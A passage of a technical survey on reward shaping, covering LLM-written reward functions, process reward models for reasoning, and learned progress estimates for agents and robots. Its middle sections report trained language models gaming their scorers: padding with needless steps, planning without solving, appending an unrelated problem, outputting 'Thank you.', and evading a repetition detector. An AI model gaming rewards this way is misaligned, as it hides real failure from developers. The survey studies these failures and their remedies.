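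*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward functions written by language models go wrong. In most of the experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, and an agent trained on it for 3,000 episodes in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time.

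One lap around a block of four squares takes four forward steps and four turns, and earns 0.08. Over an episode of 640 steps, the laps earn 6.4, while reaching the goal in MiniGrid earns at most 1. With Wang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the laps are still worth about 1, as much as reaching the goal immediately. Rewarding changes in any potential computed from the agent's position and direction would have given a total of 0 per lap before discounting.

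Wang and colleagues call this failure reward flooding. Another common failure was that the model misunderstood the environment, for example by assigning the wrong numbers to the agent's actions. These errors disappeared from the code when the prompt fully specified the interface. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

They also tried an iterative method. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the language model received its previous code, the agent's success rate and average reward, and warnings about likely failures. It could then revise the function up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

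| Task | No added reward | One attempt by the model | Revised by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the first two tasks, where the agent must find a key before it can finish, even a single attempt helped on average. But results varied widely between runs, and in a separate analysis of DoorKey-8×8, differences in the generated code accounted for about 96% of the variation. In the last two tasks, which are mostly about navigation, agents did better with no added reward than with rewards written by the model or by people. In FourRooms, the rewards written by people did worse than the model's.

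Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards don't guarantee policy invariance. Giving each bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which route is best. For example, a bonus for picking up a key can make it worthwhile to fetch a key that the task doesn't require.

A potential can reward milestones without this side effect. Klassen describes one from the 1999 paper, for a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal:

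Φ = −(4.5 − n)·t/5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes. Each flag raises Φ by t/5, and wandering between flags earns nothing. With Φ set to 0 at the goal, every successful run from the start receives the same total. A language model could write a function like this in place of the reward itself, and a few lines of fixed code could compute the differences.

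It is less clear how much the diagnosis contributes to the revisions' success. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numbers from the trial run, with no description of common failures, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. A general list of failures to avoid, without a diagnosis of the current code, brought it back up to 87.6% and 70.7%. They then compared first attempts with revisions based on the same information, using three language models on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

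The warning about reward flooding could flag useful progress signals as well as harmful ones. It appeared whenever the average reward in the trial run was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Early in training, an agent that has learned to find the key but not yet to finish can also collect a lot of reward with little success. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

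## Failures of step scores in language-model training

Developers also train neural networks to score each step of a language model's written reasoning and use the scores as rewards. Models trained on these scores have written pages of needless steps, planned solutions without carrying them out, and answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

### From step labels to rewards

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The current state and action fully determine the next state, because the program just appends the token to the text. Responses have a finite length, so γ is usually 1. The task reward normally comes at the end, for example when a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem.

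A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the score, depending on the training labels. A score trained on correctness labels indicates whether the step itself is sound, while a score trained on value labels estimates the chance that a solution continued from that step will end in the right answer.

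People can write correctness labels by hand. Value labels take less work to produce, because a program can have a language model complete a partial solution several times and check the answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used eight completions and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. This test is lenient, since a step from which only 10% of completions succeed still passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A step that contributes nothing can also pass, as long as the model can still reach the right answer after it.

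For a label y of 1 or 0 and a score r between 0 and 1, training usually minimises

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

For a step labeled 1, this loss is about 0.1 if the score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1.

The simplest way to use the scores in reinforcement learning is to add them up. For a response with K steps, the reward is

α(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + reward for a correct answer,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues set α to 1 and the reward for a correct answer to 5.

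### Why accurate scores can still pay for padding

Suppose a perfect scorer gives 1 to every correct step and 0 to every error. With the weights above, a model that solves a problem in five steps earns 5 + 5 = 10. If it first restates the question in ten ways, it earns 20, because each restatement is a correct step. If a response can have up to 30 steps, then 30 true statements with no answer earn 30, three times as much as the short solution.

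Like a lap on the bicycle, a restatement earns a reward without bringing the solution closer to completion. Even perfect value scores have this problem. If the chance of success is 0.8 both before and after a sentence that adds nothing, the sentence's correct score is still 0.8. The change in the score is 0, which matches the sentence's contribution.

In terms of shaping theory, the fault is a nonzero potential at the end of the episode. The state contains all the text so far, so no state recurs, and the running total of the scores is a function of the state. If Φ is that total, each step's reward is exactly Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. But because the terminal potential is not zero, the model keeps the whole total when the response ends. In Grześ's example with two goals, the learner kept a potential of 1,000 in the same way.

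A scorer can also be wrong, for instance by giving nonsense a high score. This error does not depend on adding up scores, so it can mislead training even when each response receives only one.

### Needless steps and unfinished solutions

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added summed step scores to the reward, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the data and fell sharply later. The model filled its responses with short steps, some just a single word or an emoji.

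One response to a question about a number sequence began with vague steps such as "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It ended with an emoji and the words "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The total reward was 146.42, of which a correct answer could have supplied only 5. The vague steps scored too high, but the nonsense did receive low scores. It still raised the total, because the step scores were added together and even the low ones were positive. At 0.15 each, 34 such steps add more reward than a correct answer.

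Negative scores for mistakes don't solve the problem. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind HuRL) found this while developing a method called PURE, which they describe in *Stop Summation* (2025). Their process reward model was trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human-written correctness labels. In one training example, a response had three steps of planning and six of working, some of them wrong.

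| Step | Score | Sum of scores from this step on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| Planning 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| Planning 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Working 1 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| Working 2 | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| Working 3 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| Working 4 | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| Working 5 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| Working 6 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Cheng and colleagues considered the negative scores reasonable. But training uses the sums in the last column, so it made all three planning steps more likely and all six working steps less likely, even though the first working step had scored 0.90. Stopping after the plan would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt, and the model learned to plan without solving the problem. Training on summed scores collapsed at training step 25, with or without an added reward for correct answers. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks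 was about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model.

Dividing by the number of steps creates new problems. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried the reward

0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · (1 if the scorer accepts the solution).

A solution with one wrong step out of five has a correct-step ratio of 0.8. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19, the ratio rises to 0.95, although the mistake is still there. On one problem, the model reached the same correct answer in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later.

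Another rule gives each step in a K-step response a reward of 1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is wrong, then subtracts the average reward per step across all responses to the problem. If one correct solution has a single step and another has four, the first gets one reward of 1 and the second gets four of 0.25, so the average is 0.4. Subtracting it leaves the one-step solution with 0.6 and the four-step solution with −0.15 per step, or −0.6 in total. Models trained with this rule put the whole solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same result when they subtracted an average score per step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score.

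### Scorers that models learned to fool

The most extreme failure in *ScalePRM* did not involve summing step scores. PRM800K required 800,000 human-written labels to cover 12,000 problems, so Rahman and colleagues used a language model to label the steps instead. The model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority vote determined each step's label. They used these labels to train process reward models that judge each step in words and then give a final verdict of yes or no. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward was based only on this verdict, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

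The average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell to almost zero. The model had learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one it could solve. In one case, the question was how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The scorer graded the matrix problem and gave the response full marks.

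PURE reports a different weakness in step scoring. It used a process reward model as the only source of reward, with a formula that removes the incentive to pad. Training went well until about training step 270, when the model began to write only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all, and received high scores. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a step does not depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." can therefore score well because it contains no error as the opening of a longer response.

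Checking final answers also misses some failures. At step 361 of another run, which combined checked answers with doubled process rewards, the model began producing long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. Training collapsed by step 365. The answer checker did not account for repetition, and the process reward model's training data contained nothing like it. When Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive responses a reward of zero, the model learned to produce forms of repetition that their detector missed.

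### Clipping, differencing and taking the minimum

Gao and colleagues tested two ways to stop padding from paying. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

min(r_k − η, 0).

Clipping gives good steps zero reward and poor steps negative reward, so extra steps can never raise the total. However, the losses have no limit, and clipping can discourage a necessary step that the scorer rates poorly.

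Differencing, which they call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

r_k − r_{k+1}.

The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step receives nothing, so the total is r₁. Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the subtraction reversed, since shaping would reward each step with the new score minus the previous one. With Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k, so each step gets credit for its own score and later steps can't increase that credit. With shaping and a terminal potential of zero, they would add up to −r_{k−1}, which step k can't affect.

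Delta can therefore change which response is best. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, lowering the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points reduces the expected reward by 0.25. An opening step that has this effect but scores 0.3 higher still increases the expected total.

PURE replaces the sum with the minimum, so a response is worth min(r₁, …, r_n). Steps up to and including the worst one receive this value, and later steps receive 0. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight,

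exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T),

and adds up the results. With T = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. An extra step can't raise the minimum, but it might lower it, so this rule favours short responses.

The following table compares the rules on three invented responses. A correct answer is worth 5, the clipping threshold is 0.8, and the shaping column uses a potential of 0.5 for the prompt and 0 at the end.

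| Response | Answer only | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct; scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 5 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Correct; scores 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| No answer; 40 steps scoring 0.9 | 0 | 36.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Only shaping leaves the two correct responses tied, as they are under the task reward. Clipping, Delta and the minimum do not restore policy invariance, but they limit what a model can gain by padding. Whether a correct response always outscores a wrong one depends on the weights. Under Delta, the step scores can add at most 1, so a correct response always outscores a wrong one when correctness adds 5. In PURE, correctness adds only 1. A correct response whose worst step scores −0.70, as in the earlier example, totals 0.30 and loses to a wrong response whose worst step scores 0.40.

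In Gao and colleagues' experiments, clipping and Delta each prevented the collapse, but the step scores then contributed little. Accuracy was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward alone. Across six models, using both changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points relative to the answer reward alone. The gain was more consistent when the models sampled their answers at random, ranging from 0.4 to 1.8 points.

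PURE's results are better on speed than on final accuracy. Models trained using the minimum matched the accuracy of models trained only on checked answers in about 30% as many steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 49.3% with process rewards alone and 48.3% with checked answers alone. Combining process rewards with checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3% and prevented the "Thank you." failure. But nearly all of its lead came from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three averages were between 45.3% and 46.0%.

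These modest gains are consistent with the wider evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome scores at choosing among several candidate solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### Format checks and gating by outcome

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appended problems with a format check:

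reward = (1 if the format is valid) · (1 if the verdict is yes).

A valid response has exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With this check, the best model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known answers. The check worked in practice but comes with no guarantee, because it blocks one known trick and the next one may satisfy the format. Policy invariance does not help here, because the scorer's output is itself the task reward.

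If a program can check the answer independently, the designer can let step scores matter only within the limits set by the outcome. The reward that multiplies a quality score by the correctness of the answer, discussed earlier in connection with GRPO, works this way. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use subtraction instead. A large general-purpose language model lists the wrong steps in a response, usually by a vote among four critiques, and each token receives

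2 · (1 if the answer is correct) − 1 · (1 if the token is in a wrong step).

Tokens in a correct response receive 2 or 1, and tokens in a wrong response receive 0 or −1. Every token in a correct response therefore has a higher value than any token in a wrong one, which limits the damage step scores can do. The scheme is not policy-invariant, because it favors correct answers with fewer flawed steps, though many designers would want that.

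The bound disappears if the penalty is too large. With a penalty of 2, a flawed step in a correct response receives 0, the same as a sound step in a wrong response. With a penalty of 5, the flawed step receives −3. Xie and colleagues tested penalties of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5 on a small model and measured average accuracies of 28.8%, 29.4%, 28.5% and 27.4%, respectively. The first three are close, so the exact balance may matter little. When the penalty was too high, the model wrote longer responses full of simple, correct steps and got fewer answers right.

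Rahman and colleagues also tried a gate on individual steps. If a response did better than average, only the steps judged correct received credit, and if it did worse, only the steps judged incorrect received blame. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. But the same process reward model scored both the steps and the whole response, so a language model that exploits its mistakes can also get past the gate. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew so long that the reward model missed most of the errors in them, and the gate no longer had much effect.

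### Fading the weight to zero

Step scores can also go wrong when the program neither adds them up nor uses them to judge the result. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent had to select shots, put them in order, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions, a task called Fine Cut. They trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 from six others.

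One language model judged the agent's individual turns, giving each a score of −1, 0 or 1. The outcome score came from automatic checks and a different language model. The training signal for turn t of attempt i was

A_i + λ(r_{i,t} − μ_t)/σ_t,

where A_i is the attempt's advantage based on its outcome, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn across attempts at the same task. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5. After update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. In another run, λ was 0.5 until update 20, then followed

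λ = 0.5 · [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

until it reached zero at update 30, where u is the number of the update.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Faded weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

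With a fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting footage and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it overused habits that had helped early in training. One possible mechanism is that the judge's instructions reward new information but give 0 for routine file operations. If seven attempts inspect more footage and score 1, while an eighth saves its finished edit at the same turn and scores 0, the eighth attempt's process term is 0.5 × (0 − 0.875)/0.354, or about −1.24. That could cancel the credit for an outcome more than one standard deviation above average.

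Of the remedies here, only fading restores the original objective exactly. Once λ is zero, the outcome alone determines which policies are optimal, however badly the judge scored the turns. But the agent may not unlearn bad habits in the updates that remain. Zhao and colleagues also chose the schedule after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, and their comparison used one training run per method. PIES, which fades out advice in a similar way, needed different fading speeds for good and bad advice.

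Researchers still dispute whether explicit step scores are necessary. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sullivan and Koller that GRPO with only an outcome reward already contains an implicit process reward. They also cite a 2026 paper by Pu and colleagues, which argues that outcome rewards can be enough on long tasks if the agent explores widely. The trailer results give each side some support. On the three shorter tasks, training with the faded scores averaged 0.568, barely above the 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. Nearly all the benefit came from Fine Cut, where attempts averaged more than 60 turns. The untrained agent's attempts also mixed good and bad turns most heavily on that task, and an outcome reward can't separate good turns from bad ones within a single attempt.

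## Learned progress estimates for agents and robots

The film-editing agent's judge scored each turn separately. A judge can instead score the state of the work and reward the agent for changes in that score, so that looking at the same footage twice earns nothing. Several systems from 2026 do this, both for agents that use software and for robots. They estimate progress using programs that check the work, language models or videos of experts. Most of the systems that train language models also keep a non-zero terminal potential, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at a task, and a safe signal leaves no differences when every attempt fails.

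### Estimates from checking programs

Many software tasks come with a program that checks at the end whether the agent has succeeded. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs this program after every turn. In one example, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others. The program has one check for each of these three changes, and Φ is the fraction of checks that pass. The reward for a turn is 0.5 times the change in Φ, and an attempt that passes every check receives a further reward of 1. Reading the list of alarms therefore brings no reward, and switching an alarm back on brings a negative reward that cancels the one for switching it off.

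Nothing is discounted and Φ starts at 0, so an attempt's total is

S = R + 0.5·Φ_end,

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A terminal potential of zero would remove the second term. Ma and colleagues keep it so that failed attempts can teach the model something. When they trained their smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters (4B), 54.9% of the groups with no success contained attempts with different amounts of progress.

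ProCredit compares whole attempts by S, as GRPO compares them by outcome. It then adds a second term for each turn t,

R + 0.5(Φ_end − Φ_{t−1}),

minus the average of this quantity over all turns in the group. A turn that passes a check gets more credit than the next turn, by exactly the progress reward it earned. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps, averaged over three training runs.

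| Model | GRPO, outcome only | GRPO with final progress added to the score | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9B | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35B | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

The best of four outcome-only methods scored 67.5%, 77.0% and 78.5%, so ProCredit's lead shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.2 as the model grows. Ma and colleagues point out that larger models fail less often, which leaves less for a progress signal to add.

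The method in the middle column uses the same total for each attempt as ProCredit, yet it barely improves on GRPO. ProCredit also subtracts Φ_{t−1}, which is already fixed when the turn begins. On average, subtracting it can't favour one action over another, only make the updates more or less noisy. ProCredit's extra gain therefore probably comes from less noisy updates rather than a better goal.

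By the same argument, a safe version would have a limited effect. With a terminal potential of zero, the credit for a turn would be R − 0.5·Φ_{t−1}. Credit would still differ between neighbouring turns according to the progress between them, but on average the updates would point in the same direction as updates based on the outcome alone. A safe signal can do more for a learner that estimates each step's value from its estimate for the next step, as Q-learning does.

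The discount factor mattered more than the choice of signal. When Ma and colleagues changed γ from 1 to 0.95 in the per-turn term, completion fell from 78.2% to 68.2% for the 9B model and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the 35B model. Discounting the outcome gives the early turns of a long attempt less credit than those of a short one, so the models learned to take fewer turns. Some tasks need those extra turns, and on tasks of medium difficulty the 9B model's success rate fell from 78.7% to 64.8%.

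*Tev* obtains finer checks by building each task backwards from its answer. In one task, the agent must turn six months of messy retail records into a clean database. A program first generates the correct database, then corrupts the files it gives to the agent. Because the program has the correct result for every stage, it can score each one from 0 to 1. A stage's credit can't exceed the lowest score among the stages it depends on, so correct-looking totals computed from a wrong sales table earn nothing. Φ is the weighted average of these credits. The designers admit a task only if 14 attempts to game its score all earn 0.

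The total reward is R + 0.25·Φ_end. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. In a probe of the database task, two versions of a 27B model failed all 192 attempts, but Φ varied within every group. One attempt finished the database but never submitted it, so it had a Φ of 1 and a task reward of 0.

The controlled comparison in *Tev* is small, with one 9B model, 18 tasks and one training run per reward. Outcome-only training left the average graded score at its starting value of 0.25, while progress rewards raised it to 0.29. With five attempts per task, the model trained on progress fully solved two tasks and the outcome-only model solved one. Progress rewards also cut the computing time per training step from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours, probably because fewer groups were tied and had to be replaced. A version that rewarded the level of Φ at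 every turn also scored 0.29, but more of its attempts ran out of room before submitting anything, a kind of delay that rewarding the level encourages.

### Progress without a separate task reward

In ViStep-RL, Chen and colleagues, whose theorem on loop-neutral rewards appeared earlier, go further by making the final answer part of the potential. Their agents must store what they see in each image for later use, and each task is a graph of subgoals. A subgoal counts only if all its prerequisites hold and its evidence traces back to the right image and tool call. Φ is the share of subgoals that count, plus partial credit for retrieving the right records. The penalty for an invalid action or a wrong answer equals the value of an average subgoal.

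With these penalties, a failed attempt can score higher than a successful one. In a task with ten equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, an attempt that completes the first nine without error but never answers scores 0.9. An attempt that completes all ten with two errors scores only 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. ProCredit and *Tev* prevent this by adding a separate reward of 1 for success.

The totals matter less in ViStep-RL than they would elsewhere, because training weights each action mainly by its immediate reward. But this also means that an action that only prepares for progress, such as moving on to the next image, earns no reward and gets no credit for the later progress it makes possible.

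The experiments separate the effect of the reward from that of crediting individual actions. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes that a 7B model completed with every piece of evidence in order.

| Reward | Credit shared across the attempt | Credit for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Change in progress | 54.0 | 60.0 |

Each change adds about 5 to 6 points, so a study that makes both changes at once and credits the whole gain to the progress estimate overstates the estimate's effect.

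Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of progress reward, using a 3B model and 500 episodes. Rewarding the change in progress led to 25.8% completion, compared with 23.8% with no progress reward, a difference of ten episodes. Rewarding the level of progress led to 22.6%, slightly worse than no progress reward.

### When a near miss outranks a success

Ma and colleagues defend their terminal potential with two results. First, any successful attempt scores higher than any failed one, because success adds 1 and a failed attempt can at most match a successful one's progress. Second, if some policy completes the task with certainty, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always succeed.

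Both results are correct, but the second does not establish how the score ranks policies that sometimes fail. Suppose the score is the outcome plus final progress, so a success scores 2. Policy X succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise makes no progress, so its expected score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Policy Y succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise reaches progress of 0.9, so its expected score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. If these are the only policies available, maximizing the expected score selects Y, although X succeeds more often.

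The systems give progress less weight than this, which helps.

| Weight on final progress | Expected score of X | Expected score of Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.45 | Y |
| 0.5, as in ProCredit | 0.90 | 0.975 | Y |
| 0.25, as in *Tev* | 0.75 | 0.7375 | X |
| 0, outcome only | 0.60 | 0.50 | X |

Y wins whenever the weight is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A smaller weight makes reversals rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Tev* includes a bound on them: with weight λ, a policy that succeeds with probability p can beat a more successful one only if the gap between their success rates is less than

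λ(1 − p)/(1 + λ).

For λ = 0.25 and p = 0.5, this limit is 0.1, equal to the gap between X and Y. If Y's success rate rises to 55%, its expected score becomes 0.789, higher than X's 0.75.

Ma and colleagues note that AppWorld is deterministic and has a reference solution for every task, so a policy that always succeeds exists. No model in their experiments came close to that, and ProCredit's models completed between 53% and 79% of the test tasks. At that level, training selects among imperfect policies like X and Y. A model could come to resemble Y by passing the easy checks first and running out of turns before the hard one. Success still has the highest score, so further training may move the model beyond this behavior, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

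Ma and colleagues concede that their result fails for tasks that no policy can complete with certainty. For those tasks, they write, the score trades success for partial completion, which is the purpose of scoring partial completion. Whether that trade is good depends on the task. Setting two of three alarms correctly may be useful to the user, but a half-finished database migration may be worse than none. ProCredit reports strict success rates, so its gains don't come from counting near misses. The average graded score in *Tev* includes partial credit, but the share of attempts that fully solved a task was also slightly higher with progress rewards (7%) than with outcome-only training (6%).

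### Estimates from resemblance and general knowledge

Some tasks have no checks to run halfway through. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SCPO, a method for finding progress in failed attempts by comparing them with a successful attempt at the same task. A ready-made text-matching model scores how closely each step of a failed attempt resembles each step of the longest successful attempt in the group. A step earns credit if its match is close enough and lies further along the successful attempt than any match already credited.

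This credit is not a difference of potentials. It is never negative, so an agent loses none of it by undoing its work, and only the rule against repeated credit limits the total. Xu and colleagues limit the risk by comparing whole attempts only by their true outcome and using the credit only to compare actions taken in the same state. SCPO also needs at least one successful attempt to work.

On ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark of household tasks, a 1.5B model trained with SCPO succeeded 93.7% of the time. GiGPO, the outcome-only method SCPO builds on, reached 86.7% in its own paper with the same settings. On WebShop, an online shopping task, the success rates were 74.8% for SCPO and 65.0% for GiGPO.

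When Xu and colleagues removed the rule against rewarding the same progress twice, success on ALFWorld fell by 3.6 points to 90.1%. Theory predicts a drop, but this is weak evidence for it because each figure averages three runs, and the runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The effect also varied by task, with success falling from 90.9% to 77.8% where the agent had to place two objects and rising to 100% on two other types of task.

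Another option is to have a general-purpose model judge how far the agent has got. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *World Potential Model* for text agents in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, where the tasks are simple science experiments. For each task, they prepare a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. A 32B model that has not been trained to estimate progress reads the history of an attempt and picks the most advanced milestone the agent has matched, and the value of that milestone is Φ.

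The reward for each step has the correct form, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), but the program adds up these rewards with a smaller discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The intermediate potentials therefore no longer cancel, and Zhao and colleagues say that the result is not policy-invariant. They want the credit to depend on when progress happens. HuRL uses the same deliberate mismatch, with λ in place of ρ.

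However, this makes distant success count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and ρ is 0.9. If an agent reaches a halfway milestone immediately and then gets stuck, its first action gets a credit of 0.5. If it instead works for 15 steps and finishes the whole task on the last one, that step brings 1 for progress and 1 for success. Fourteen rounds of discounting shrink this total of 2 to 0.46, so the first action gets less credit than it would if the agent got stuck halfway.

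The method beat GRPO in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.1 to 8.3 points. The largest gain was for a 7B model in ScienceWorld, from 66.4% to 74.7%. Two things besides the model's general knowledge could have contributed to these gains. The milestones come partly from one successful expert run per task, which GRPO does not use. The method also credits individual steps, which added 5 points in ViStep-RL even with an outcome reward.

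### Estimates from images

For robots, the estimate usually has to come from a camera. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use the safe form on simulated robot arms that open doors, press buttons and operate a kitchen. A small vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, sees two images and a sentence describing the goal. It states which image is closer to the goal. A separate network then learns a score r for single images, chosen so that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 2 is

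e^{r₁} / (e^{r₁} + e^{r₂}).

The potential is this score squashed to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 0.9, except at terminal states, where it is zero. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the cap of 0.9 keeps the reward for arriving positive. The network keeps learning during training, and mixing its old and new scores could have broken the guarantee. But the program recomputes the shaping rewards of all its stored steps after each update, so at any moment they all come from a single potential.

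Across seven tasks, with five runs each, the shaped learner did better than one that received only the task reward, clearly in five tasks and slightly in two. The unshaped learner had to reach the goal by luck, and in many runs it never did. In the button-pressing task, the shaped learner also reached the best policy sooner than one with a detailed reward that engineers wrote with access to exact positions.

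*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) learns the potential Φ from videos of experts. Its network takes the first image of a task, the current image and the goal, and predicts what fraction of the time between start and goal has passed. The robot's reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Tan and colleagues say this guarantees policy invariance.

But the method adds no task reward to that difference. When the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the guarantee of preserving the set of optimal policies rules out nothing. With a terminal potential of zero, every behaviour would earn the same total reward. If the terminal potential is kept, the network's final prediction is in effect the task reward. Tan and colleagues report that ProgAgent outperformed other rewards learned from video, such as Rank2Reward, and learned real manipulation skills even when half the demonstrations were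 failures. Those comparisons show that it is a good learned reward, but not how it compares with rewarding the outcome.

### How accurate the estimates are

The vision-language models in Müller and Kudenko's experiments were often wrong. Across 10,000 image comparisons per task, their accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave. Always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Randomly ordering the images limits the damage from this bias, because similar pairs then get contradictory labels, which push the learned scores together, and a flat potential gives little guidance in any direction.

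Zhao and colleagues found much higher accuracy with text. When asked which of two situations showed more progress, seven models were right 92.5% of the time on average. They averaged 74.7% on the harder task of placing a single situation on the list of milestones, where random guessing would have scored below 20%. The model that supplied the training rewards placed 86.7% of situations correctly in ALFWorld and 70.0% in ScienceWorld.

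These tests are easier than rewarding a learning agent at each step. Müller and Kudenko took their test images from expert runs, which contain few of the mistakes a robot makes while learning. In ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues left out pairs of situations with nearly equal progress, but a reward for each step depends on comparing situations one step apart, and many of those are nearly equal.

Mistakes and recoveries are the hardest cases, and the correct label depends on how the researchers define progress. For ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues measured progress by the number of steps left in an expert's plan. If an agent needs a plate but puts it back in the cupboard, the plan gets longer and the measured progress falls. Scores based on checks of the current state, as in ProCredit and *Tev*, also fall when an agent destroys finished work.

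Elapsed time never decreases, so a progress label based on it rises even when the robot loses progress. In a 100-frame video, a robot might pick up a cup at frame 30, drop it at 40, retrieve it at 70 and put it on a table at 100. The label is 0.35 at frame 35, when the robot is holding the cup, and 0.55 at frame 55, when the cup is on the floor. A network trained on these labels learns to rate a dropped cup as closer to the goal than a held one. A pause causes a smaller error of the same kind, because the label rises while nothing happens.

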